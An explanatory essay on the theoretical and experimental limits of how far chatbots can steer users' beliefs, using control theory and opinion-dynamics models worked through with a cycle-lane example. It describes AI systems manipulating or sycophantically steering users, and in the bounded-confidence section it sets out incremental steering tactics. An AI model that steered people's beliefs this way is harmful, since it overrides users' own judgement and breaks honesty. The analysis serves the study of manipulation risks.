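# Limits on how far conversational AI can steer its users' beliefs

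## What does it mean to steer a belief to a chosen state?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that hold a dialogue in ordinary language. Most of them run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, including about politics, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), and these conversations can change what people believe. Steering a belief means moving it toward a particular state, called the target, whether or not anyone intended the change. Researchers study how far steering can go by using mathematical models of opinion change and rational belief revision to prove what messages can do to an idealised listener, and by running experiments to measure what messages do to real people.

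### A control question, turned round

Engineers first asked this question about the chatbot rather than its users. In early 2023 the operator of a popular chatbot limited public access to it after users had coaxed it into writing things that readers found spooky or outrageous. That May, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked in *Taming AI Bots* (2023) whether someone could bring a language model to any state by choosing the right prompts. The question comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system to a desired condition by adjusting its inputs. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Kalman in 1963: a system is controllable if the right inputs can take it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time. The review's example is a rocket, with thrust as the input and altitude and velocity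 as the state.

Soatto and colleagues define the state as the last C tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation, where C is fixed. Each new token pushes the oldest one out. The model and the human take turns adding tokens, and the human acts as the controller. With enough randomness in its choices, the model could in principle produce any string of tokens, but nearly all such strings are gibberish with a probability close to zero. The researchers therefore consider only sentences that somebody might have posted on the internet, and conclude that a prompt can produce a given meaning almost for certain. Their proof requires that, with the rest of the conversation fixed, each choice of one particular token yields a different next token, and that every possible next token can be obtained this way. They postulate that well-trained models come close enough to meeting this strong condition,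 but they call the postulate "the most fragile element" of their analysis and had no practical way to test it.

Others have since tried it on actual models. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), objected that leaving out gibberish makes the earlier result hard to apply, and let an optimiser search for prompts of any kind up to ten tokens long. In at least 97% of cases, it found a prompt that made the model produce the correct next token of a test passage. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *GenCtrl* (2026), looked at measurable properties of whole replies, such as length and formality, and found that models are rarely controllable even on simple tasks. The two results are compatible, since forcing a single token is much easier than controlling a whole reply. But full control can't be assumed even for a machine that one can inspect.

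When a chatbot tries to steer a person's belief, the person is the system, the chatbot's messages are the inputs, and the belief is the state. Rosenberg, who works at an AI company, diagrams this in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), starting from a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heater on or off. Rosenberg replaces the house with a human user and the setting with a sponsor's goal. The AI sends a message, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg thinks this could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed. Rosenberg may be right, but the loop alone can't establish it, because the result depends on how strongly the system responds to its inputs, which the diagram doesn't show. A thermostat wired to an undersized heater runs the same loop, but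 the house stays cold. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) applies the same engineering vocabulary to whole populations.

The original argument also relied on the chatbot's starting point no longer mattering once the opening prompt leaves the window, after C+1 steps. The reversal loses this property because people remember what they used to think. If a first opinion keeps influencing every later one, some states may remain unreachable however long the conversation runs.

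### Target, reachable set, controllability

Take a woman who reads the statement "the council should replace the parking on the high street with a cycle lane" and rates her agreement at 30, on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot argues for the lane, and whoever set it up would like her at 80. So 80 is the target. Suppose that the chatbot may send ten messages, that the best ten would bring her to 55, and that the most irritating ten would push her down to 20. If she can also end up anywhere in between, her reachable set runs from 20 to 55, and the target lies outside it. Write x0 for her opinion before any conversation, U for the messages allowed and t for their number:

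R(x0, U, t) = all opinions x such that some choice of t messages from U takes her from x0 to x.

Her neighbour, who starts at 60, has a different reachable set. Her own set also changes if the chatbot can send a hundred messages or is allowed to lie.

Controllability requires far more: the allowed messages must be able to move her from every starting point to every point from 0 to 100. It fails if even one combination of start and target is unreachable, so its failure is only weak reassurance. A chatbot that could take anybody to 95 but nobody to 100 would fail the test. For continuous scales, Cheng and colleagues relax the requirement and count anything within a stated margin of the target as a hit. That is sensible for people too, since they rarely mean 80 as opposed to 78.

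How would anyone find out what the reachable set is? With a machine, by trying. Cheng and colleagues prove how many tries are enough. Divide the scale into N bins, ignore any bin that randomly drawn messages hit with a probability below p, and accept a risk δ of missing one of the others. Then the number of conversations m has to satisfy

m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) ).

For ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 104 conversations, all of which must begin from the same state. An engineer can reset a language model before each conversation, but a person can have only one first conversation about a cycle lane. Experimenters who study people therefore have to compare groups, which gives them only a lower bound on what is reachable. If some message brought people like her to 55, then 55 is reachable for them, but if no tested message did, a better one may still exist.

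### Five limits that are easy to confuse

The question of what a chatbot could make someone think is partly about which beliefs it can produce and partly about how often it would succeed. This distinction is central to *Taming AI Bots*, in which a model may be able to produce any meaning with some small probability, but is controllable only if it can be made to do so with near-certainty. A small probability is enough for a fraudster who writes to a million people, but not for someone who needs to change one particular official's mind.

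Soatto and colleagues point out that the reachable set shrinks when the time allowed is short, such as a prompt engineer's working day. A theorem about where opinions settle after endless conversation may therefore have little bearing on a fourteen-minute chat, the median length in the policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. In control theory, a system can also reach a state without staying there, as when the woman who says 55 at the end of the chat says 32 a month later.

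The last limit is how much text, money, time or trust the steering uses up. Bhargava and colleagues look for the shortest prompt that works because longer prompts use more computation. With people, attention is usually the scarce resource, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that long, sustained exchanges are hard to reproduce with unpaid participants.

Any one of these limits can hold without the others. A proof that no message produces complete certainty does not rule out a message that makes someone 95% certain, and a shift that fades within a week may still be enough if the vote is tomorrow. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) uses Floridi's term "hypersuasion" for influence that is irresistible, overpowering and yet cheap to deploy at scale. Read as a claim about control, the term implies wide reach, near-certainty and low cost, each of which needs its own evidence.

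### Two ways of writing down a belief

The cycle-lane rating is an opinion, measured as agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. This suits statements about what ought to happen. For a factual claim, such as "cycle lanes reduce the takings of nearby shops", a probability fits better. The probability that a person gives the claim before a message is the prior, and the probability they give it afterwards is the posterior. An opinion of 70 is different from a probability of 70%, because someone who mildly likes the lane can rate it at 70 without any doubt.

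The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, 80% gives 4, 90% gives 9 and 99% gives 99. Odds make the arithmetic of evidence easier because, for someone who reasons by the rules of probability, evidence multiplies them. A message that doubles the odds moves such a person from 50% to about 67%, but only from 90% to about 95%. No finite number of doublings reaches 100%. On the opinion scale, however, anyone can choose 100, so whether the top is reachable depends partly on the scale used.

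### How experiments report a change

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate a policy stance on three questions, each from 0 to 100, and averaged the answers. The participants then had a text conversation and answered again. A control group talked with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics, because second answers drift even without persuasion. The effect is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' average answers afterwards, adjusted for their initial answers. In the first two studies, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points.

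The same paper uses percentage points for positions on the agreement scale, for the share of opponents who changed sides and for pennies donated out of a £1 bonus, so it helps to check what each figure measures. An average also doesn't show how the movement is distributed. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14, or that one person in five moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. These cases are very different for reachability, which is about individuals.

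Other studies divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. This lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it also makes the same shift look larger in a group whose members mostly agreed with each other to begin with. If their standard deviation is 10 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.5 standard deviations.

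In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues count how many people "flipped" from one side of 50 to the other. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. They report the ratio of the odds of flipping after a chat to the odds in a control group. These odds describe how common flipping was in each group, not how likely a person thought a claim was to be true. The control group read cards that favoured one side, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did as well as the one-sided cards, not that it had no effect.

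### Who aims, and by what means

An AI can steer a user to a belief that nobody chose. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. After long conversations with it, Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never wanted it to persuade anyone of that. Burtell and Woodside discuss the case in *Artificial Influence* (2023), and they leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion for this reason.

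Steering of this sort can come from how developers train a system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system that learns from human feedback will often have an incentive to change people if doing so takes little effort, because its reward depends on what they do. Steering can also come from agreeableness. Chatbots that adapt too readily to their users risk reinforcing the views those users already hold, according to *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025). This is related to sycophancy, the tendency to confirm what the user has said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model of how false beliefs grow in conversations with chatbots, found that the chatbot's influence on the human stayed detectable for nine messages, and the human's influence on the chatbot for only four. When each side influences the other in this way, the target is just the belief the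 messages tend toward.

Lawyers still want to know whose purpose was behind the steering. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking to the intention of the designer, the product or the user, or to foreseeable effects. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) endorses a test of whether the system itself reasons or plans about how its behaviour affects some objective.

The other distinction, between rational persuasion and manipulation, concerns the means of influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as influence through honest and rational arguments, which leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. It describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised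 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The entry also raises problems for the popular idea that manipulation must be hidden. Guilt trips and nagging, for example, are manipulative even though they are hard to miss.

Selecting which evidence to present is the awkward case for chatbots. If the cycle-lane chatbot cites ten sound studies in favour and leaves out three sound studies against, every sentence is true, but according to the encyclopedia entry, merely choosing which accurate information to present might be manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulation by counting eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. One-sided selection is not on the list, and could hardly be, since they instructed both versions of the model to argue for one side.

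Neither distinction changes the mathematics. If the same woman reads the same ten messages in the same circumstances, she ends up with the same beliefs, whether a campaign manager planned the messages or a training process happened to favour them. A planner can choose any allowed sequence of messages, including the one a habit would produce, so it can reach any belief the habit can. Banning lies or guilt trips shrinks the set U, and perhaps the reachable set, but doesn't change the definition. Manipulative methods also don't reliably change beliefs more. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use manipulative cues in conversations about public policy, the share of its replies that contained them rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, with no significant difference in how many people changed their beliefs.

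The grounds for complaint differ between these cases. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always involves the first, because it works around a person's judgement. The second depends on whether the belief changes and whether the change is bad for the person. If the chatbot shames the woman into supporting the lane, she has a grievance even if the lane is a good idea. If it gives her honest reasons that happen to lead her to a wrong conclusion, the fault lies in the outcome. If nobody meant to change her belief, there may be no one to accuse of manipulation, but the developer can still be held responsible for failing to measure how the chatbot affects its users.

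## How far can one persistent voice pull a person who holds on to a first opinion?

The oldest mathematical models of opinion change treat it as averaging: people hear other opinions and move part of the way toward them. J. R. P. French proposed a model of this kind in 1956, and the usual version carries the name of M. H. DeGroot, who stated it in 1974. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, set it out as follows. Each member of a group gives every member, themselves included, a weight of zero or more, and each person's weights add up to 1. A person's next opinion is the weighted average of everybody's present opinions:

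next x_i = a_i1·x_1 + a_i2·x_2 + … + a_in·x_n,

where a_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j.

For one user and one chatbot, the group has two members, and one of them never budges. Take again the woman who rates the cycle lane at 30. The chatbot argues for full support, so its message position u is 100 whatever she replies. She gives that position the weight w and her own present opinion the rest. In each round, meaning one message and one revised opinion,

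next x = (1 − w)x + wu.

### Averaging with no anchor

If w is 0.1, the first message closes a tenth of the 70-point gap and brings her to 37. The second closes a tenth of the remaining 63 points and brings her to 43.3. After t rounds the gap is 70 × 0.9^t, which puts her at 69.9 after eight rounds and 72.9 after nine. If the chatbot's sponsor has lowered the target from 80 to 70, she passes it in the ninth round. With enough further messages, she gets arbitrarily close to 100.

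If the sponsor wants exactly 70, the chatbot can argue for 70. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, prove an upper bound on how long this takes. On a scale from 0 to 1, if a listener gives the controller a weight of at least ω, arguing for the target in every round brings the listener within a distance δ of it after at most log δ / log(1 − ω) rounds. For a weight of 0.1 and a margin of 5 points in 100, the bound is 29 rounds, whatever the target and starting opinion. A person who revises opinions in this way is therefore controllable if a near miss counts as success.

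The result depends on w staying constant, but people get tired of being lectured. Hegselmann and Krause analyze what happens when a listener gives less and less weight to a speaker whose opinion never changes. If the woman gives the chatbot a weight of 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, she still ends up at 100. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, she stops halfway, at 65. The outcomes differ because the first series of weights adds up to infinity and the second has a finite sum. If attention fades fast enough, it can therefore keep even someone with no attachment to a first opinion from reaching the target.

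### The pull of the first opinion

Averaging models have an awkward habit of ending in universal agreement, which real communities rarely manage. Robert Abelson wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions that researchers find in actual towns. Friedkin and Johnsen proposed in 1990 that people keep returning to where they began. In their model, a fixed share θ of each new opinion, the anchor weight, comes from the person's first opinion x0, and ordinary averaging supplies the rest. For one user and one chatbot the rule is

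next x = (1 − θ)[(1 − w)x + wu] + θx0.

To find where this leads, suppose that her opinion has settled at a value x*, so that another round leaves it unchanged. Then x* stands on both sides:

x* = (1 − θ)(1 − w)x* + (1 − θ)wu + θx0.

Moving the x* terms to the left gives x* a coefficient of 1 − (1 − θ)(1 − w), which multiplies out to θ + (1 − θ)w. Dividing by it gives the resting point:

x* = [θx0 + (1 − θ)wu] / [θ + (1 − θ)w].

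Each round multiplies her distance from the resting point by (1 − θ)(1 − w), so she moves toward it whatever her current opinion is.

Her opinion settles at a weighted average of her first opinion, with weight θ, and the chatbot's position, with weight (1 − θ)w. If θ is 0.2 and w is still 0.1, those weights are 0.2 and 0.08, a ratio of five to two, so she moves two-sevenths of the way across the 70-point gap and stops at 50. She is at 35.6 after the first message, 46.1 after the fifth and 49.0 after the ninth, when she would have passed 70 without the anchor. She never reaches 70 with the anchor, however many messages the chatbot sends.

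No sequence of messages can move her higher than constant advocacy of 100. A higher message position or a higher present opinion always makes her next opinion higher, so replacing any message with one at 100 can never leave her lower later on. Constant advocacy of 0 would take her down to about 21, so her reachable set runs from there to just under 50, however long the conversation. Her neighbour, who starts at 60, has a reachable set of the same width, from about 43 to 71, so the same chatbot can bring the neighbour to 70.

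Even a small anchor weight can limit how far the chatbot moves the woman. If w is 0.1, any θ above about 0.07 keeps her opinion from reaching 70. If θ is 0.2, the chatbot's weight w would have to exceed a third for her to pass 70. Even if she replaced her current opinion with the chatbot's in every round, so that w was 1, the anchor would stop her at 86. Experiments would have to determine which values of θ and w describe real people.

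The anchor also decides what happens afterwards. Once the chatbot falls silent, w is zero and the rule reduces to

next x = (1 − θ)x + θx0.

Her opinion falls from 50 to 46, then to 42.8. After nine silent rounds it is below 33 and still moving back toward 30. If she were not anchored to her first opinion, she would stay wherever the last message left her.

This kind of pull can occur without a sponsor planning it. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) applies the same rule to a reader and a news recommender designed only to maximise clicks. Each article is for or against some proposal. The reader is more likely to click on articles for the side she favours, and 95% of the time the recommender shows whichever side has earned the higher share of clicks so far. With the weights in the paper's main simulations, and its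 scale converted to run from 0 to 100, a reader who starts at 65 settles on average around 80 if the recommender ends up showing mostly articles in favour, and around 35 if it ends up showing mostly articles against. Which of these happens depends on a few early clicks. The 45-point gap between the two outcomes doesn't depend on the reader's first opinion.

### Why opinions stay in range

If the chatbot's position u stays fixed, the user's opinion stays between her first opinion x0 and u, whatever the values of θ and w. Her next opinion is an average of x, u and x0, with weights (1 − θ)(1 − w), (1 − θ)w and θ. None of these weights is negative and they add up to 1, so the result can't be higher than the highest of the three opinions or lower than the lowest. In the first round x equals x0, so she lands between x0 and u. In each later round all three opinions already lie in that range, so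 she stays in it. If the chatbot varies its position, the range runs from the lowest to the highest among her first opinion and all the messages so far. Mathematicians call such a range a convex hull. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, state the same bound for groups, with and without anchors.

Under this bound, a chatbot that argues for 100 can't push the woman below 30, so the model can't represent the earlier example, in which irritating messages sent her down to 20. That omission looks fairly harmless. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), describes a 2016 experiment in which Takács and colleagues showed people opinions at various distances from their own. Participants moved toward the other opinion more often than away from it, and neither distance nor dislike of the source reliably pushed them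 away. A 2024 follow-up found weak signs of repulsion, and only when strong disagreement was combined with ideological difference.

The bound also means that a chatbot arguing for 60 can't move her past it to 65. This is harder to accept, because a message in these models is a number, while a person hears reasons. The same review covers a 2013 experiment by Mäs and Flache, in which the exchange of arguments could explain polarisation without anyone being repelled by anyone else. People seem to pick up arguments for the side they already lean towards. A chatbot that makes a moderate case for the lane to a mild supporter may supply reasons that move that supporter well past the chatbot's own position.

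### A user who ignores distant opinions

Hegselmann and Krause study another kind of resistance, which they call bounded confidence. A person takes account only of opinions within a fixed distance of their own. In the original model, everyone within that distance gets equal weight, so a lone chatbot would get a weight of one half. For a fair comparison, we keep the woman's weight on the chatbot at 0.1 when its position is within 10 points of hers and set it to zero otherwise. We leave out the anchor for now.

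A chatbot that argues for 100 is 70 points away from her opinion, so she doesn't move at all. But if it argues for 40, she moves to 31, and if it then argues for 41, she moves to 32. By staying exactly 10 points ahead, the chatbot moves her 1 point a round, so she reaches 70 after 40 rounds instead of nine. Above 90, it can no longer stay 10 points ahead, so the gains shrink, but she still moves toward 100. Bounded confidence alone slows steering but doesn't put any additional target out of reach.

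Hegselmann and colleagues prove that this tactic works in general. A controller who keeps stating an opinion at the edge of the listeners' confidence can bring n people, who also influence one another, to a chosen target in at most (2n + 1)/ε + 2 rounds, where ε is the width of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that everyone inside the window has equal weight and that the starting opinions and the target lie at least ε from the ends of the scale. For one person and a window of 10 points in 100, the limit is 32 rounds. The controller states whatever opinion works at the moment. For example, a chatbot whose sponsor wants the parking removed would start by arguing that the idea deserves only 40 out of 100. The researchers call this approach "completely opportunistic", but add that one could also describe it as perfect diplomacy.

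Now give her back the anchor. If the chatbot always stays d points ahead, the rule becomes

next x = (1 − θ)(x + wd) + θx0,

and she comes to rest at x0 + (1 − θ)wd/θ. With θ = 0.2, w = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 4 points above her first opinion. The campaign that would have taken her all the way stalls at 34. For a woman who starts at 30, the four combinations compare as follows.

| | After 1 round | After 9 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
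|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor, hears every message | 37.0 | 72.9 | 91.5 | 100 |
| Anchor of 0.2, hears every message | 35.6 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| No anchor, window of 10 points | 31.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Anchor of 0.2, window of 10 points | 30.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 34 |

The two assumptions together limit persuasion so tightly because each blocks the tactic that works against the other. Someone with a narrow window but no anchor can be moved a long way by many small steps, because every gain stays. An extreme message can move someone with an anchor but no window, up to a point, because it pulls harder the further away it is. When both assumptions apply, the window caps the forward pull at 0.8 points a round, while the anchor pulls her back by 0.2 points for every point she has moved. The two pulls cancel once she has moved 4 points, so she can only be brought to opinions between 26 and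 34, a range of 8 points.

How reassuring this is depends on whether people really have such windows, and the evidence is mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which participants kept their opinion, copied another person's or compromised. The difference in confidence between the two people predicted their choice, but the distance between their opinions didn't. However, a 2021 survey experiment on wealth redistribution by Balietti and colleagues found that people converged more with a peer they felt close to. The width of the window also matters. For the woman with an anchor of 0.2, each extra point of width allows another 0.4 points of movement, until at a width of 50 points she can reach 50, the same as someone who hears everything. Bounded confidence therefore gives almost no protection to voters who will listen to all but the most extreme views.

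### Messages of any size

The range bound rests on an assumption that is easy to overlook: that u can't go above 100. Solving the resting-point formula for u gives the message position that would hold her at any chosen target g:

u = g + θ(g − x0) / [(1 − θ)w].

For a target of 70 the answer is 170. A chatbot impatient enough to want 70 in a single round would need a message at 530, followed by 170 for ever after. If inputs may be of any size, the limit on reach disappears, and an anchored person is as controllable as anyone else. (A person with a narrow window would ignore such messages, of course.)

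A message at 170 has no clear meaning, because nobody can more than fully agree that the council should build a cycle lane. A longer or more skilful case for full agreement is still a case for 100. In this model, a more skilful case has a larger w, and even a w of 1 leaves her at 86. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for opinions on a scale with two ends. It is less safe for factual claims written as odds, because odds have no upper limit and one piece of evidence may be a thousand times stronger than another.

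Control theorists often allow inputs of any size because it makes the mathematics easier. A theorem showing that a controller can steer an opinion network to any state may therefore depend on inputs larger than any message could supply.

### Targets that won't stay put

Keeping a person away from a first opinion they hold on to takes continued pushing, even when there is no limit on how hard one can push. Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Sparse One-Step-Ahead Optimal Control of Time-Varying Affine Opinion Networks*, study a controller that can push people's opinions directly and by any amount, but is penalized for effort. They prove that a group in which some people are anchored to their first opinions can hold a common opinion without further pushing only if all the anchored people started with that opinion. For one anchored person, the only opinion that lasts without pushing is therefore the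 one they started with.

They then simulated five people with opinions between 0.18 and 0.97 and a target of 0.2. In each round the controller could push up to three of them, all by the same amount. When the five had no anchors, the controller brought them to the target and made its last push in round 36, or in round 51 when the five interacted in the reverse order. When they had anchors at 0.2, it finished by round 22. When the anchors were elsewhere, from −0.10 to 0.45, it was still pushing when the simulation ended. By then the opinions were repeating a five-round cycle, and the total error (the square root of the sum of the five squared distances from the target) was still 0.17.

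A version with one user shows that the controller's endless pushing and its failure to reach the target have different causes. Suppose the controller can add any number of points directly to the woman's opinion. At the target of 70, she is 40 points above her anchor, which pulls her back by a fifth of that distance each round, so the controller has to add 8 points every round to keep her there. The anchor alone makes this constant pushing necessary. The controller misses the target because its effort is penalized. If it weighs squared error against half the squared push, as in the simulation, it ends up adding 7.3 points a round and her opinion settles at 66.4. A smaller penalty would bring her closer to 70. In the five-person network, the controller also misses because it has to give everyone it pushes the same push, though they need different ones.

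A leaflet campaign can't keep up this kind of pressure. A chatbot that somebody consults every morning might, at very little cost.

### Does the anchor stay where it is?

The limit on reach comes from one term, θx0, which never changes. One defence of keeping it fixed is that the first opinion stands for influences that continue after the conversation starts. Rossi and colleagues use it to encode beliefs that the reader acquired from past experience or from people she trusts. The woman's friends who run shops on the high street, for example, will still be there after the chat. There is also empirical support. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) builds on the Friedkin-Johnsen model and cites experiments with human subjects and real-world data that validate it. But a good fit over one discussion can't show whether the term is permanently fixed or shifts slowly.

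Researchers also disagree about what the anchor is. The survey paper *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) treats it as an innate opinion that stays private and fixed while the opinion a person expresses changes. On that reading, the chatbot changes only what the woman will say, not what she privately thinks, so her answer of 50 on a questionnaire reflects something like politeness.

If the anchor is private, it may also differ from the first answer she gives. Pokharel and Dantu found signs of this in language models. They had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms, see one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease often rose above every copy's starting value, which the range bound rules out. When they added a hidden anchor for each copy, their predictions explained 44% of the variation in runs not used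 for fitting, compared with about 5% without the anchors. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, the hidden anchors made the predictions worse. The arithmetic would be the same for a person. Suppose the woman says 30 because she has barely thought about the lane, but everything she cares about puts her anchor at 60. The same chatbot, with the same weights, would now take her to 71. A limit calculated from her first answer would be 21 points too low.

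The most consequential possibility is that the anchor moves. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a "concatenated" version of the model, in which people enter each new discussion anchored to the opinions they held at the end of the last one. Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026) note in *Intransigence or compromise* that researchers have used this version to study the climate negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. If the woman's anchor moves this way and each conversation runs until she settles, she ends the first at 50, the second at 64.3 and the third at 74.5. She therefore passes 70, the target that no single conversation could reach, during the third, and she eventually approaches 100. If she also has a window of 10 points, she gains 4 points per conversation and needs about ten conversations to reach 70. In both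 cases, the moving anchor removes the limit on how far she can be pulled and leaves only a limit on how fast.

Wang and colleagues show how far one persistent person can pull a group whose anchors move. In their example, one person starts at 1 and four start at 0, all with an anchor weight of 0.1, and they hold a series of discussions. The group ends at 0.2, the plain average of their starting opinions. The researchers then add a vote after each discussion and assume that anyone too far from the result won't move at all in the next discussion. With this change, the dissenter holds firm while the others give ground and move their anchors, and the group ends at about 0.71.

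An anchor that moves only partly has the same long-run effect. Suppose that after each conversation the woman's anchor shifts by a tenth of the distance she moved, and that she drifts back to the new anchor before the next one. She then passes 70 in her nineteenth conversation, which takes less than three weeks if she talks to the chatbot daily. After the first conversation, however, she would drift back to 32 instead of 30, a barely noticeable difference. An experiment that followed her for a month after a single chat would have to detect those 2 points to show whether repeated conversations could ever bring her to 70.

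## What changes when users also hear each other and rival systems?

The woman who rates the cycle lane at 30 has so far heard nobody but the chatbot. Suppose that she also talks it over with a friend every evening, and leave out the anchors for now. Call the woman A and the friend B, with opinions a and b. A gives a weight of 0.1 to the chatbot's position u, 0.6 to her own view and 0.3 to B's. B never uses the chatbot and gives 0.5 each to A's view and his own. In each round,

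next a = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1u

next b = 0.5a + 0.5b.

Once both opinions have settled, the second line holds only if b = a. Replacing b with a in the first line gives a = 0.9a + 0.1u, so a = u. Both friends therefore end at the chatbot's position, even though B never used the chatbot.

B only delays the chatbot. If A and B both start at 30 and u is 100, A passes 70 in round 13 and B in round 16, whereas A alone needed nine rounds. *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves* (2020) shows more generally that in a connected network of this kind, arbitrary influence over one individual is enough to eventually bring everybody to any given opinion.

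Anchors change the friend's effect. If A and B both have an anchor weight of 0.2 and a first opinion of 30, A settles at 45.6, rather than the 50 A would have reached alone, and B settles at 40.4. B's influence therefore reduces the chatbot's effect on A by 4.4 points, but B, who never spoke to the chatbot, moves 10.4 points. An experiment that measured only A would find a smaller effect than if A were alone and would miss B's two-fifths of the total movement.

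### A second chatbot

Now let B consult a rival chatbot that argues for v. B gives it a weight of 0.1, leaving 0.4 for A's view and 0.5 for his own. There are still no anchors. The second line becomes

next b = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.1v,

and solving the two lines together gives the resting opinions

a = 0.625u + 0.375v and b = 0.5u + 0.5v.

If the first chatbot argues for 100 and the rival for 0, A settles at 62.5 and B at 50. The first chatbot can no longer bring A to 80, even without an anchor. The rival limits it as the anchor did before, but only while the rival keeps talking. If B stops using the rival and goes back to his old weights, both friends drift to 100.

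The two chatbots get equal weight from their own users, but the first has more influence overall because B gives A's view a weight of 0.4, while A gives B's only 0.3. A therefore passes on more of a chatbot's influence than B does. The friendship also keeps A's and B's opinions close together. Their resting opinions differ by an eighth of the distance between the chatbots. Even when the chatbots are at opposite ends of the scale, that is only 12.5 points.

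### Why passing the rank test says little

Engineers have a standard test for whether inputs to a few members of a linear network can control all of them. It is Kalman's rank condition, which *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) states in one line. Write W for the table of weights that n people give one another and c for the column of weights that they give the chatbot. The test lines up n columns,

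c, Wc, W²c, …, Wⁿ⁻¹c,

and the network is controllable if and only if no column is a mixture of the others. The first column shows how a one-point change in a message moves each person in the same round. The second shows what remains of that change, and where it has spread, one round later. If all the patterns are independent, a controller can combine messages sent at different times to produce any change it likes.

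With one chatbot, the columns for A and B are (0.1, 0) and (0.06, 0.05). The first moves only A and the second moves both, so neither is a multiple of the other and the network passes. It would fail if B ignored A. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* points out that a network is uncontrollable when no signal can reach one of its members. The network would also fail if A had two friends who listened to her in exactly the same way, because no message could then push those two apart.

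Passing the test means that the chatbot can put A at 20 and B at 80, starting from 30 each, in two rounds. To do so it has to send a message at 1,030 and then one at −670, and A has to pass through an opinion of 130 on the way. Keep the messages between 0 and 100 and the result collapses. From one round to the next, the gap between the friends follows

next (b − a) = 0.1(b − a) + 0.1(b − u).

The last term can add at most 10 points, so B can never get more than about 11 points above A, which is less than the 60 the chatbot needed.

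The test also ignores how strong the influence is. The rank is the same for almost all non-zero weights, so A and B would still pass if A gave the chatbot a weight of 0.0001. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) criticizes the condition because it "only gives a binary metric for controllability". Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a state that unlimited messages can't reach is also out of reach for limited ones.

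### Everyone ends among the stubborn sources

A more useful theorem for bounded messages is called containment. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) proves it for people who average one another's opinions while some stubborn sources never change theirs. If every person hears at least one stubborn source, directly or through others, everyone's opinion ends up within the range of the sources' opinions, wherever it began. If anyone is beyond the reach of every source, this result is no longer guaranteed.

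The theorem assumes fixed sources, constant non-negative weights and no anchors. *Containment Control for a Social Network with State-Dependent Connectivity* (2014) relaxes the assumption of constant weights by letting links come and go as opinions change, provided there is always a path from some source to each person. People with bounded confidence, who ignore views far from their own, may break that condition.

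Containment still holds when people are anchored to their first opinions, but the range is wider. The tutorial shows that each first opinion can be treated as an extra, imaginary person who never changes their mind. *Containment Control Approach for Steering Opinion in a Social Network* (Rastgoftar, 2025) does this by including people's first opinions among the inputs, alongside those of the stubborn sources. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of all these inputs.

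The theorem is loose for A and B, since it allows anything from 0 to 100 and they end at 62.5 and 50. It gives a tighter range when the sources agree. Rival systems limit one another only to the extent that they disagree, so if every popular chatbot argued for something between 60 and 80, then without anchors everybody would end there, including people who started at 5. Such agreement is plausible. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* compared language models from five families on contested topics and found their expressed opinions largely similar, perhaps because their training data overlap.

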